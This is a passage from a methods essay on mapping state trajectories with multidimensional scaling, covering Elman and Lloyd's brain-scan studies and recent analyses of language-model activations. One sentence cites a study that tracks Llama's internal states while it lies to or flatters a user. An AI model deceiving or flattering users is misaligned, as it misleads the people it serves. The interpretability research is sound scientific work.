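Elman could compare the paths of different sentences because he drew them all on the same axes. With multidimensional scaling, a researcher has to deliberately arrange for shared axes. Suppose N inputs each produce a state at T moments. The researcher can scale all the states jointly, which requires a distance matrix with (N × T)² entries, or scale each moment separately, using an N × N matrix for each. The separate matrices have N² × T entries in total, fewer by a factor of T, but they contain no distances between states at different moments.

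In *Time Curves*, Bach and colleagues first drew each person's brain scan on its own map, and warned that curves drawn this way could not be compared accurately. They then took scans that two programs had each cleaned of noise, calculated the distances between all moments in both versions, and scaled everything together into one map. In all 21 people, the two curves had similar shapes, but one was larger and lay to one side of the other. Separate maps would have lost this offset, because the position of each map is arbitrary.

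Vernier, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Time-Dependent Multidimensional Projection Techniques*, compared joint and separate maps on ten datasets, from football statistics to the weights of networks in training. Their results for PCA also apply to classical scaling of Euclidean distances. Within a moment, distances on the map correlated with the original ones about equally well for joint maps (0.778) and separate maps (0.784). Between moments, the distance a point moved on the map correlated with the change in its data at 0.586 for joint maps and 0.312 for separate ones. Vernier and colleagues computed each separate map from scratch, so some of the movement between those maps probably came from flipped or swapped axes rather than changes in the data.

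With t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbours together, joint maps kept 43 per cent of each point's neighbours on average, and separate maps kept 57 per cent. But movement on the separate maps was almost unrelated to movement in the data, with a correlation of 0.020.

With only a few dimensions, joint scaling can also obscure the differences of interest. If a hundred pictures all raise the activity of the same large group of neurons, and the responses differ only slightly, the first axes will show the general rise and the hundred paths will nearly overlap. The map would then show little about when the brain begins to distinguish faces from fruit, which is the best reason for scaling each moment separately.

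### Turning the maps to match

Separate maps must be aligned before they can be read as a sequence. Suppose a face is at (1, 0) and a fruit at (−1, 0) on one map, and they are at (0, 1) and (0, −1) on the next. The distance between them is 2 on both maps, so their relation has not changed. But joining each item's positions across the two maps would make the pair appear to rotate by 90 degrees.

Procrustes alignment removes such differences. Let X and Y be two maps of the same inputs, with one row of coordinates per input and the average position at zero. The program looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings Y closest to X:

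$$\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|X-YQ\|^2,\qquad Q=UV^\top\ \text{ where }\ Y^\top X=U\Sigma V^\top .$$

The factorisation on the right is the singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that is very quick for maps with two or three columns. With many maps, the program turns them all to match one of them and averages the results. It then turns them all to match that average, computes a new average, and repeats these two steps until the average hardly changes.

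Lin, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Representational Dynamics with Multidimensional Scaling Alignment*, applied this to recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two monkeys, a region involved in recognising objects. The monkeys saw 100 grey pictures, 20 each of faces, fruits, places, body parts and objects. Each 821-millisecond recording began 100 milliseconds before the picture appeared, and the picture stayed on screen for 300 milliseconds. They slid a 21-millisecond window along the recordings and calculated cross-validated distances between the responses to all the pictures in each window. They then applied multidimensional scaling to each window's distance matrix separately and aligned the resulting maps. The alignment used the identity of each picture but not its category, so it could not create the categories by itself.

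Lin and colleagues drew the result with time as a third axis and averaged the paths within each category. The categories separated about 80 milliseconds after the picture appeared and were most distinct at about 150. Faces and fruits moved apart first, places later, and objects and body parts last. After the picture vanished, the paths gradually came together again, with some oscillation. The researchers suggest that the brain may sort objects in stages, from easy distinctions to harder ones.

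These times are readings from a plot. A proper test would use the distance matrices, which the alignment doesn't affect, to find when distances between categories first exceed distances within them by more than chance. The 21-millisecond window also blurs the timing, so small differences in when two categories separate mean little. An early split on the map could also reflect simple visual differences. Lin and colleagues attribute the quick separation of faces and fruits to how distinctive they look, so the evidence for staged categorisation is weaker than it appears on the map.

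Procrustes analysis can also stretch or shrink the maps, but Lin and colleagues allowed only rotation and reflection. A map's direction and handedness are arbitrary, so aligning them loses no information from the separate matrices. Its size is not arbitrary. If the distances between pictures double between 80 and 150 milliseconds, rescaling would draw both maps at the same size and hide the separation that the experiment was meant to find. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) repeats the restriction to rotation and reflection.

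The rule makes sense only if the scaling method keeps the original units, as classical scaling does. Nonmetric scaling uses only the order of the distances within each matrix, so a larger map at 150 milliseconds would not show that the pictures had become more distinct.

Alignment can't remove every jump between maps either. If the second and third eigenvalues are 3.1 and 3.0 at one moment and the two directions swap order at the next, a two-dimensional map replaces the second direction with the third. The points then jump even though the distances have barely changed, and no rotation within the map can undo it. Keeping an extra dimension during alignment, or starting a stress-based program from the previous moment's map, makes such jumps less likely.

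### Movement that every point shares

In a 2022 paper, Lin describes the aligned maps as a frame of reference that moves with the points. Alignment minimises the movement of the whole set, which makes changes in the points' arrangement easier to see but removes any movement common to all of them.

Suppose that at 150 milliseconds every picture raises the activity of one neuron by 10. The distances between pictures stay the same, so the map does too, although the brain is in a very different state. A rotation of all the patterns together in activation space would be equally invisible. In one case the loss can be written exactly. Let xᵢ(t) be the pattern for input i at moment t, m(t) the average over all inputs, and eᵢ(t) the difference between the two. Then, for any two moments s and t,

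$$\frac1N\sum_i\|x_i(t)-x_i(s)\|^2=\|m(t)-m(s)\|^2+\frac1N\sum_i\|e_i(t)-e_i(s)\|^2 .$$

The first term on the right is the shared shift, which separate scaling removes completely. The aligned maps can show only the second term, except for any part of it that comes from a shared rotation.

The same shape therefore means different things in the two designs. When a path returns to an earlier position on a joint map, the network has returned to a similar state, if the matrix confirms it. On aligned maps, a return means only that the inputs are arranged relative to one another as they were before. Their activations may all have moved to a distant part of activation space and have the same arrangement there. Points that appear to settle on aligned maps may still be moving together through activation space.

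A researcher can recover the shared shift with little computation by calculating the distances between the averages m(t), which needs only a T × T matrix, and plotting them next to the aligned maps. Lin and colleagues thought the full joint matrix would take too much computation. If their 21-millisecond window moved by one millisecond at a time, the matrix would have 6.4 billion entries, compared with 8 million for all the separate matrices together. But neighbouring windows would share 20 of their 21 milliseconds. Windows that don't overlap would leave 39 moments and about 15 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. Using fewer windows does not address Lin and colleagues' other objection, that nobody yet knew how best to compare segments from different times.

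A researcher who tracks a single input over time, such as a sentence in a recurrent network or a conversation in a language model, has to compare the moments directly and place them all on one map. A separate map for each moment would contain only one point, so there would be nothing to align the maps by.

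## Lloyd's experiments: looking for past and future in the present state

A path on a map shows how states follow one another, but not whether a single state contains information about the states before and after it. Dan Lloyd looked for such information in an artificial network and in scans of people's brains. He expected to find it because of Edmund Husserl's early twentieth-century analysis of the experience of time.

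### Husserl's premise

Husserl thought that every moment of experience has three parts. Someone listening to a melody hears the present note, retains the notes that have just sounded and anticipates the ones to come. He called these parts primal impression, retention and protention. Without the last two, the listener would hear a series of separate tones. The retained moment had the same three parts, so each experience contains an ordered series of earlier ones, as Klincewicz (2011) explains in *Neural correlates of temporality?*

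Lloyd added the assumption that conscious experience is identical to brain activity. If both are right, a brain's present state must carry information about its recent and expected states.

Lloyd had already argued in *Consciousness and Its Discontents* that experience depends on the brain state alone, because a brain in a vat that received the right signals would have the same experiences as one in a body. This gave him a reason to study brain states without reference to the outside world. What a state represents, however, depends on its connections to other things. If only one courier ever visits a remote cabin, its doorbell reliably indicates her arrival but has no experience of her. Lloyd also describes each experience as a point in an orderly space of possible experiences, in which a sunset lies near a sunrise and far from a clambake. This makes distance between brain states a natural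 thing to measure.

The philosophy website Conscious Entities objects that the signals to a brain in a vat must come from somewhere, such as a camera, a model or a computer program, and that the brain would be experiencing that source, however badly it misunderstood it. This counts against Lloyd's claim that experience is never of external things, but not against his narrower claim that identical brain states come with identical experiences. His experiments depend only on the narrower claim.

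Lloyd held that retention requires the present state to contain the previous one, "not just some aspect of the prior now, but all of it". Francisco Varela and Tim van Gelder required much less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Husserl, the Brain and Cognitive Science*, they thought a system retains its past simply because its present position in activation space is the end of a particular path. Rick Grush replied that every physical system would then have retention. The depth of a puddle, for instance, depends on recent rain.

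### A network that waits for a sound

Lloyd described his artificial network, CNVnet, in *Radiant Cool* (2003), a book that is half detective novel and half theory of consciousness. CNVnet was an Elman-style simple recurrent network. Its inputs represented two sounds, a "beep" that came at random and a "boop" that always followed after a short, fixed delay. The network learned to predict exactly when each boop would come. Reviews of the book describe this task but don't give the number of units.

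The task requires the network to keep track of time. If the delay is silent, the input is the same at every step, so only the hidden pattern can distinguish the delay's first step from its last.

According to Monahan's review of *Radiant Cool*, Lloyd used the network to compare ways of recording a brain. An electroencephalogram (EEG) is too general because it picks up the summed activity of many neurons, while recording a single neuron is too specific. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) falls between the two, but the usual analyses average and smooth the images, which hides how the units work together. Lloyd argued that multidimensional scaling of whole patterns was a better method.

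In the eight-unit example, a different set of four units is on at each moment, so the summed activity is always 4 and the network seems not to change. Unit 4 is on at the first four moments and off at the fifth, so you can't tell the first four apart by recording it alone. Averaging all five moments gives activations of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. These averages show which units were on most often, but they would be the same if the moments had come in any other order. Only the whole activation patterns give a different point for each of the five moments.

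Lloyd found evidence of past and future in the network's present state by training a second network, the "metanet", with CNVnet's hidden patterns as its input. After several million training cycles, the metanet could extract the current input, the next output and, less accurately, the hidden layer's entire previous state from a single pattern. Lloyd compared these with Husserl's primal impression, protention and retention, but he did not claim that CNVnet was conscious. Monahan credits the finding to multidimensional scaling, but a scaling map shows only which states are alike.

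The next output is the least surprising of the three, because CNVnet calculates its output from the hidden pattern. Recovering the previous state is more interesting, but it loses too much accuracy to meet Lloyd's own standard. Some loss is hard to avoid in any network of this kind. A hidden layer of eighty units would have to store its eighty previous activations as well as the new input, and those eighty would have to contain the eighty before them. With limited precision, newer information gradually replaces older information.

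Conscious Entities reports that the reconstruction did not work when CNVnet was running at random, so the metanet could not extract the result from just any activity. It also points out that a task about waiting the right length of time may have biased the result. A network that has to count the steps since the last beep needs a distinct state for each step, and on a fixed schedule that state also identifies what came before and what comes next. A network that named the colour of each picture in a random series would not need to retain the previous picture, so finding retention in that network would have been better evidence that it is a general feature of such networks.

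### An earlier map of tasks

Lloyd had first used scaling on brain images for a different purpose. *Terra Cognita* (Lloyd, 2000) argued against the view that each part of the brain has its own job. He tabulated which of 38 Brodmann areas, regions of the cortex that anatomists distinguish by their cells, were active in each of 35 PET experiments. The average area was active in five of the 35 tasks, and area 6 was active in 26. Six areas were active in only one task each, but each was active alongside about nine others.

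He then treated each experiment as a point in a space with 87 dimensions, one for each brain region on his list, and scaled the space down to three dimensions, with a stress of 0.13. An online version of the work, *Multidimensional scaling and the space of mind*, calls the stress "quite low" without giving a value, and puts the number of original dimensions at about 50 in one place and 110 in another. The number of experiments also varies, from 36 in the text of the paper to 35 in its table and 34 in Trinity College's *Welcome to the Labyrinth of Consciousness*, which let visitors move through the map in three dimensions.

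Tasks tended to group by the sense that received the input. Lloyd projected the points onto a globe, where hearing tasks lay around the north pole, vision tasks around the south pole, and touch and movement tasks in a broad band around the equator. Three tasks with sounds lay among the movement tasks, well away from the other hearing tasks. This makes sense because people moved their eyes in time to a metronome in two of them and moved a hand when they heard a tone in the third.

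To check the fit, Lloyd made five random datasets with similar statistical properties. Their average stress was 0.246 (standard deviation 0.006), compared with an average of 0.137 for five runs on the real data. He reports p < .0001 for the difference, but this is misleading because the five runs used the same data. They measure only how much the result depends on the program's starting positions, not how much it varies across independent samples of brains or tasks. Still, the average stress for the real data is about 18 standard deviations below the random average, so the real data clearly have some structure that the random data lacked.

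Some of that structure may come from the list of regions. Lloyd allowed regions to overlap, so one peak of activity could count toward both a small area and the lobe containing it. When regions' values rise together, the data need fewer dimensions. If the random data had no such overlaps, they would have been harder to fit for that reason alone. The online version describes about 50 areas chosen to minimise overlap, which would have made the comparison with random data fairer.

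Lloyd took the good fit as evidence that the brain is a distributed processor, in contrast to the layer of eighty single-purpose units, which no three-dimensional map can fit well. But a brain made of specialised modules could also fit well. Suppose it had one module each for vision, hearing and touch, and each task activated only one of them. All tasks that used the same module would share a point, and the three points would form a triangle, which fits on a flat map with no error. Low stress therefore rules out a separate region for every task, but not a few specialised modules that many tasks share. The table of Brodmann areas is better evidence for Lloyd's conclusion than the map.

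The points on this map have no time order. Each point stands for an experiment averaged over several people, so a line from a reading task to a metronome task would not be a trajectory. The map therefore can't support or undermine anything Husserl said about retention.

### Brain scans in sequence

In 2002 Lloyd published a study in the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience* that compared brain activity at different moments. He reused fMRI scans from four earlier experiments, in which people responded to a circle's changing colour, looked at faces, houses and chairs, read words silently, or did tasks that combined visual memory with eye movements. The original researchers had averaged over groups of volunteers, but Lloyd analysed 27 people one at a time. He used the whole brain, so each image became one activation pattern with a value for every small block of tissue.

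Lloyd predicted that if a conscious moment contains a detailed record of the moments before it, images taken close together in time should be more alike than images taken far apart. Bower reports in *Spreading Consciousness* that the images fit this prediction. Each looked much like the ones immediately before and after it and differed more from those further away. Activity across the brain did not suddenly jump when someone finished a task or made a choice.

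The distance matrix is enough to establish this finding about distance and lag. Scaling makes the finding visible as a gradual path, but neither method shows that one brain state encodes another.

To look for the past and future in the present state, Lloyd again trained artificial networks, this time to take one image and reproduce aspects of the images before and after it. He did this for 21 people and reported success in every case, compared with statistically similar control data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he concluded that patterns of activation in the brain encode past patterns, especially those from the immediate past.

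A network's present state can carry information about its past and future states without resembling them. Suppose a network cycles through patterns A, B, C and D, all equally far apart. Its present pattern identifies the previous and next patterns exactly, though neighbours in time are no more alike than any other pair. A distance matrix would not show this relationship, but a trained network could learn it easily. So the trained networks could in principle have found something that scaling can't.

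Images that change slowly make the trained network's task easy. Bower describes its output as a close copy of the preceding and following images, but the present image is already a close copy of both. In a signal where each value is nine tenths of the previous one plus a random change, the present value accounts for 81 per cent of the variation in both the next value and the previous one, once the signal has settled into its usual range. Ten steps away in either direction, it still accounts for 12 per cent. A program could therefore "recover" both past and future from a signal that contains no memory of events and no expectations.

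The significance of Lloyd's result depends on what the controls had in common with the real scans. If the controls had the same average and spread but changed less gradually, the trained networks may only have detected the gradual change. A stricter control would be artificial data that change at the same rate as the brain images. It would also help to know whether the network's version of the previous image was closer to that image than to the next one, because a program that only copied the present image would produce the same output for both.

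### Blood flow and the scanner

Slow change in fMRI has several causes unrelated to consciousness. The scanner measures blood flow, which peaks about five seconds after a burst of neural activity and takes even longer to return to normal. A single brief event therefore affects several successive images. Bower cites the philosopher Antti Revonsuo, who argued in 2001 that fMRI is too slow to follow the brain changes associated with consciousness and doesn't measure neural activity directly. Scanners also drift, so even images of an inert object can change gradually over a session.

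Bradley Postle, who led one of the four original experiments, told Bower that the gradual change might simply reflect people getting used to the scanner and the task. He added that Lloyd had not statistically controlled for extraneous signals from the scanner. Grush also thought the result might be an artefact of how Lloyd processed the data.

Eliot Hazeltine, who led another of the experiments, was more encouraging. His commentary, *Focusing on the big picture with fMRI* (2002), was published alongside the study. He told Bower that the findings could offer a groundbreaking picture of how the brain works, but that researchers still had to find out whether other theories explained the global patterns better.

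A researcher could test Postle's alternatives by repeating the same short series of pictures at the start and end of a session. If each brain state reflects what the person has just seen, scans taken at the same point in the series should be alike even half an hour apart. Drift, habituation and fatigue would make them differ. Scanning an inert object would show how much of the change comes from the machine.

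Anticipation needs a separate test because a slow signal carries information about the next brain image even when the person expects nothing. A researcher could show people the same pictures in a predictable order and in a random one. If the present brain image reveals more about the next picture when the order is predictable, the difference can't come from blood flow or drift alone. CNVnet's task had this advantage, because each beep made the boop predictable.

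### Reading elapsed time

Lloyd returned to the subject in *Neural correlates of temporality* (2012), using scans of 25 healthy people during breaks between tasks. He trained support vector machines, programs that learn to separate examples into classes, to tell where an image came in a series. According to Klincewicz, the trained programs could then order images from an unrelated study quite well. Lloyd concluded that the pattern of brain activity encodes elapsed time.

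The regions that carried this information resembled the default mode network, a set of brain areas that are more active when people rest than when they concentrate on a task. The networks involved fluctuated, and none was active continuously.

Husserl's theory requires the present state to carry more than elapsed time. The length of a burning candle shows how long it has been alight, but not what happened in the room a minute ago. Similarly, a program could put brain images in order without detecting any trace of earlier events, if people or scanners tend to change in a similar direction during every session. Training the program on one study and testing it on another rules out quirks of the first study, but not a change common to both.

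Klincewicz's main objection would apply even to perfect scans. The images show differences in blood oxygen, and the programs sort them by patterns that repeat or resemble one another. Neither the images nor the sorting shows that the information is part of anyone's experience. He argues that Lloyd needs reports from the people in the scanner, and a criterion for telling conscious states from unconscious ones, to show this.

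Lloyd had anticipated this objection. He acknowledged that the brain might encode elapsed time unconsciously, but pointed to studies that link parts of the network to conscious activities such as remembering one's own past. Klincewicz answers that none of these activities is exclusively conscious. That seems right, since a region can contribute to conscious remembering while also holding information that never reaches awareness.

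He has two further arguments about the default mode network, both weaker than his main objection. Its activity drops during demanding tasks, although people remain conscious and aware of time, and its parts are only weakly connected in children under nine, who also experience time passing. But lower average activity doesn't mean that a region carries less information, because the pattern within it may still change from moment to moment. Weak connections between regions don't show that the information is missing from each of them. Still, Lloyd claims that awareness of time is present in every experience, and finding the information only during breaks is not enough to support that.

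The philosopher Geoffrey Lee also published a commentary on the paper, and Lloyd responded to both critics in *Many times over* (2012). In *The Default Mode Network and inner time consciousness*, Northoff, Buccellato and Ventura (2025) review brain activity and reports of how fast time seems to pass during meditation, depression, mania and other unusual states. Their review comes closer to the evidence Klincewicz asked for, but they still describe the link between the default mode network's features and consciousness as unclear.

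### From brain states to experience

Even if better experiments confirmed everything Lloyd reported about brain states, drawing conclusions about experience would require a further step. Yoshimi (2011), in *Phenomenology and Connectionism*, describes this step using a space of possible brain states, a space of possible conscious states, and a function that links them. If experience depends entirely on the brain, each brain state corresponds to exactly one conscious state, but nearby brain states may not correspond to similar experiences. Many different brain states could go with the same experience, and a tiny change in the brain could produce a large change in what someone feels. Lloyd needs a function that preserves nearness, at least roughly.

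Lloyd accepts part of this burden in *Time after time*, where he says that a useful theory must describe experience, give a dynamical model and show how a human brain could implement it, and that all three must describe the same thing. The scans bear on the last two requirements but can't establish the first, because a match between brain data and Husserl's description is evidence only if Husserl described experience correctly. Conscious Entities doubts that he did, and finds that only some experiences have a strong sense of past and future.

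The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a more basic difficulty. On the extensional view, an experience of change is spread over time, just as the change is. Hearing two notes in succession takes as long as the notes do, and no single instant has to contain both. Someone who holds this view can accept that each brain state contains traces of earlier ones, but say that those traces guide behaviour without being part of the experience. Lloyd's data are therefore compatible with both the extensional view and the view that a single instant of experience contains both notes.

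Even someone who accepts Husserl's theory may doubt that retention is a copy of an earlier brain state. In an illusion known as the cutaneous rabbit, a device taps a person five times at the wrist, five times further up and five times at the elbow. People feel evenly spaced taps moving up the arm, and they report feeling the second tap further along than the wrist, even though it was at the wrist. Grush proposes that the brain keeps a model of a short stretch of time and revises it as new information arrives. If so, what a person retains of the second tap differs from what the brain first registered. A network trained to recover the earlier brain state would have as its target the version that the brain had since replaced. Grush estimates that this stretch extends about a tenth of a second before and after the present, which is far too short for fMRI to detect.

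Monahan questions how much a successful result would explain. Lloyd presents his work as an answer to the "hard problem" of why brain activity produces experiences with particular qualities, such as seeing red or being in pain. On Husserl's account, every experience involves retention and protention, so they can't explain what distinguishes one experience from another. Monahan thinks Lloyd made progress on the easier problem of how a brain could implement the temporal structure that all experiences share.

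## Language models: states across layers, tokens and conversations

Most maps of language-model states from 2025 and 2026 were made with PCA rather than a method that starts with distances, partly because PCA doesn't need a distance matrix, which becomes very large when there are many states. In *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026) recorded six states for each of 8,792 maths problems. A distance matrix for those 52,752 states would have about 2.8 billion entries.

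PCA gives the same picture as classical scaling of Euclidean distances if the researcher centres the table and plots the same states that went into the calculation. Several of the studies below skip one of these steps. Without centring, PCA finds directions in which the states lie far from the origin, so the first axis may mostly show what they all have in common. If the researcher fits the axes to one set of states and projects another set onto them, the map may omit the directions in which the second set varies most.

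Many researchers now use the map only as an illustration and measure in the full activation space. This avoids the map's distortions, but not the problems of recording a network while it reads text.

### Words, positions, lengths and topics

In Elman's tree of hidden patterns, every occurrence of "boy" stayed on the same branch. Something similar happens in a transformer, where the residual vector at each token begins as a fixed vector for that token. The states at two points in a conversation can therefore be close together because the word is the same, even if everything else differs.

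A token's position also affects the model's state. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector. Ning and colleagues averaged the states at each position over many passages to cancel most of the effect of particular words. The averages for GPT-2 traced a helix. LLaMa-7B, an early Meta model, has no position vectors and instead rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, but its averages still formed a long tail of early positions leading into a dense cloud. Ning and colleagues couldn't tell whether the rotation caused this or whether later states become increasingly alike because attention mixes in more earlier tokens. A path that moves quickly at first and then settles may therefore show only that the text is getting longer.

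Positions on a map can also shift with turn number over a whole conversation. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) analysed 2,065 responses from 35 dialogues using SBERT embeddings, which are vectors that a separate network calculates from the finished text. The first principal component correlated with turn number at −0.48, so turn number accounts for about 23 per cent of the variation along that axis. These embeddings aren't activations of the model in the conversation, but a map of activations would also need to be checked for correlation with turn number.

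*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) also uses SBERT embeddings, and corrects them for topic by subtracting the average of all responses on a topic from each response. A debate about taxes and one about pets then no longer lie apart merely because of their subjects. The measurements use all 384 dimensions. For display, the study fits PCA to debates between copies of the same model and projects debates between different models onto those axes, so only the picture of the same-model debates is equivalent to classical scaling. The correction also removes real differences that go with topic. If models always ended up agreeing about pets and never about taxes, subtracting the averages would hide much of that difference.

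Differences in length can distort comparisons between answers even when the states themselves are comparable. A hundred states can vary in at most 99 directions, so a longer answer can appear more complex simply because it has more states.

### From layer to layer

Ning and colleagues ran passages from old books through GPT-2 and LLaMa-7B and recorded six activation patterns per layer at every token. Their main finding was that, in the middle layers, the outputs of attention and of the MLP (the small network that follows it in each layer) occupied separate regions of the plot. They recorded both outputs before the model added them to the residual stream.

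Ning and colleagues saw this separation in plots but did not measure it in the full space. They left the table uncentred to keep the origin in place, so their PCA plots are not classical maps. They also averaged the outputs over passages before plotting, which removes scatter and makes any separation look cleaner. But the two regions also appeared in every UMAP run, with cosine distance and no averaging, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one method.

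The meaning of the separation is less clear. Attention and the MLP write to the residual stream through different weights, so a constant difference between their average outputs would be enough to produce two regions. Subtracting each component's average would show whether anything else distinguishes them. It is also uncertain which model the GPT-2 plots show, because the paper names the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large but describes twelve layers, which is the depth of the smallest GPT-2.

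The very large states at the first position, by contrast, were measured in the full space. Ning and colleagues entered every token in LLaMa's vocabulary by itself, and the vast majority produced a huge state in the middle layers, so the effect doesn't depend on the special marker that normally opens a text. It appears after a few layers and fades in the last ones. On a map that treats depth as time, the first token would therefore seem to move far away and then return. The states at other positions grow more gradually, with a jump in the last layer. Ning and colleagues scaled all the states to unit length before plotting their progression through the layers, because otherwise the long vectors of the later layers hid everything else.

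*Representations in Motion* (2026) follows single-token residual vectors through all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while the model lies, flatters a user or answers questions about space. It uses PCA only for display and calculates cosine similarities and its measure of rotation in the full activation space.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, designed a control to separate what a layer does with a word from the word itself, which none of the above does. They wrote sequences that follow patterns such as ABBA in two vocabularies with no words in common, for example "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". Each word is a single token, so the two versions match in length and position as well as pattern.

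They then compared the final-position states from the two vocabularies, layer by layer, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). In its simplest form, CKA compares the double-centred tables that classical scaling computes from each set of states, much as the congruence coefficient compares distances. Agreement was highest in the middle layers. In those layers, a classifier trained to recognise the patterns in one vocabulary also worked best on the other, while the identity of the visible word became harder to recover.

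All of these are full-space measurements, and Zhang and colleagues supported them with an intervention. Attention runs in many parallel parts called heads. A separate analysis had identified the heads that seemed to combine information, and removing them from Gemma 3 12B reduced its accuracy more than removing random heads.

### From token to token

When a model reasons in writing, each new token adds a point to its path through activation space. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) compares such paths in two Meta models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. Anderson recorded the final-layer state at the last token of the prompt and at up to 512 generated tokens, in four subjects, and made all measurements in the full space except a clustering score, which was calculated after PCA to 50 dimensions.

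The main result is that legal reasoning "crystallises" in the larger model. The evidence is a count of the principal components needed to cover 95 per cent of the variation across prompts. Anderson also reports the ratio of this count to the typical count within one answer. Dividing the count across prompts by this ratio gives the typical count within one answer, shown in the last column.

| Subject | Prompts | Model | Components across prompts | Ratio | Components within one answer |
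|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5,000 | 8B | 501 | 9.82 | 51 |
| Law | 5,000 | 70B | 274 | 0.98 | 280 |
| Maths | 7,473 | 8B | 501 | 9.82 | 51 |
| Maths | 7,473 | 70B | 501 | 9.82 | 51 |
| Science | 500 | 8B | 237 | 4.65 | 51 |
| Science | 500 | 70B | 235 | 1.03 | 228 |
| Code | 164 | 8B | 115 | 1.12 | 103 |
| Code | 164 | 70B | 92 | 1.10 | 84 |

The ratio for law falls from 9.82 to 0.98 mostly because the count for a single answer, in the last column, rises from 51 to 280, though Anderson interprets the fall as a tangled shape unrolling. The repeated values of 501 and 51 are also suspicious, because a program would produce exactly those values if it calculated at most 500 components across prompts and 50 within an answer, and returned the next number whenever it failed to reach 95 per cent. If that happened, 501 would mean "more than 500", and the maths rows would not show that scale makes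 no difference.

The count across prompts uses only the last token of each prompt, so it describes the model before it has written any reasoning. Counts for different subjects also can't be compared, because 164 coding prompts can't vary in more than 163 directions. Anderson lists dataset size, difficulty and answer format as possible confounds. The two models come from different releases, so scale isn't the only difference between them.

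Another measure, alignment, is how closely the lines from the first state to the last point in the same direction across answers. For law, it rose from 0.72 in the smaller model to 0.94 in the larger one. Much of this rise could occur because more of the lines connect the same two tokens. Every prompt ends with the same formatting that opens the model's turn, and every answer that finishes within the 512-token limit ends with the same stop token. If the larger model finished more of its legal answers within that limit, alignment would rise even if its reasoning were no different.

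Anderson also found that successive steps had a cosine similarity of about −0.4 in every subject and both models, and attributes this "universal" zig-zag to attention and the MLP pulling in opposite directions. The value needs a baseline. Suppose the states h₀, h₁ and h₂ are independent, with the same average and the same total variance s². Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,[(h_1-h_0)\cdot(h_2-h_1)]=-s^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|h_1-h_0\|^2=2s^2,$$

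because the middle state ends one step and begins the next. In a space with many dimensions, the cosine between successive steps is then close to −0.5. States in random order would therefore zig-zag more than the Llama states do. If each state kept a fifth of the previous state's deviation from the average and the rest were new, the cosine would be −0.4. Successive words differ, and that alone could explain the result.

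Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, covered far more models, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families. They gave the models general-knowledge questions and recorded the latest token's state at every layer as each answer grew, up to 15,000 tokens. They centred each answer's states, found every state's 20 nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance, and estimated how many independent directions those neighbours spread in, but did not draw a map of the states. The estimate fell with depth, often to below ten, although the vectors have up to several thousand entries.

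Ma and colleagues also calculated an "information volume". If λᵢ are the eigenvalues that classical scaling of one answer's states would give, d is the number of units and T the number of tokens, their formula is equivalent to

$$V=\tfrac12\sum_i\log\!\left(1+\frac{d}{T}\lambda_i\right).$$

A score that combines the volume with the number of directions ranked the models in nearly the same order as reasoning benchmarks, with rank correlations above 0.9. But the formula includes d, the number of units, and larger models usually have both more units and better benchmark results. Longer answers can also contribute more eigenvalues. Comparing models of equal width on answers of equal length would be a stronger test.

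Ma and colleagues recomputed the measures on shortened answers. They report that neither this control nor two others reproduced the compact pattern, but they give no numbers. One of the other two shuffled the tokens within each path. Shuffling the recorded states can't change either measure, since both depend only on which states are in the set. The control is informative only if they shuffled the text itself and ran it through the model again.

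Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models*, recorded states at the end of each reasoning step. In their UMAP plots, faithful and unfaithful reasoning occupied different regions. This comparison may be confounded by wording and style, because the unfaithful examples were ready-made benchmark texts, each with a deliberately added error. Lv and colleagues warn that Euclidean distances between raw states can reflect a layer's scale, and they compress the states with another network before measuring distances.

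### Reasoning without words

Some experimental models do part of their reasoning without producing text. COCONUT, for example, feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input. The model receives no new token between these steps, so token identity can't explain the changes in its state. The process is more like running one of Elman's recurrent networks than ordinary text generation.

Duraipandian and colleagues compared COCONUT with CODI, which learns to match a model that writes out its reasoning. Both were built on the small, 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and took six reasoning steps per problem without writing them out. The researchers plotted the states with five methods, including PCA, UMAP and PHATE, but calculated all their measures on the original 768-dimensional states.

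In the PCA plots, early steps lay on one side and late steps on the other, while the average paths for right and wrong answers almost coincided. The largest differences between states therefore reflected how far the model had got, and the plots couldn't show whether it would answer correctly.

Duraipandian and colleagues conclude that COCONUT and CODI use opposite strategies. In their account, COCONUT keeps many lines of reasoning open, while CODI's lines converge on two modes and the model moves between these before it reaches an answer. They infer this from the shapes of the plots, but a spread-out cloud of points doesn't show that a model is following several lines of reasoning. Their numerical evidence that COCONUT is unstable is a spike in the ratio of one step's length to the previous step's. The spike comes just after an unusually short step, so it may show only that the step length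 returned to normal. They also say that shorter paths lead to correct answers in CODI, but their appendix reports slightly longer paths for correct answers in both models.

In a more informative test, they added random noise to the input and measured how far the path moved from the original. At the two lower noise levels, paths that ended in wrong answers moved further. They ran the test on versions of both models trained with SIM-CoT, which ties each unspoken step to a written one.

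### A conversation, turn by turn

To compare a model's states across a conversation, a researcher needs to record them at a comparable point in each turn. The last token doesn't work if it is "you" in one turn and "stars" in the next. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, solved this by asking the same yes-or-no questions after each turn. They supplied both answers in separate runs and recorded Gemma 3 27B's residual vector at the word "Yes" or "No". They then looked for a direction in the full space that separated true answers from false ones, without using a map or distances.

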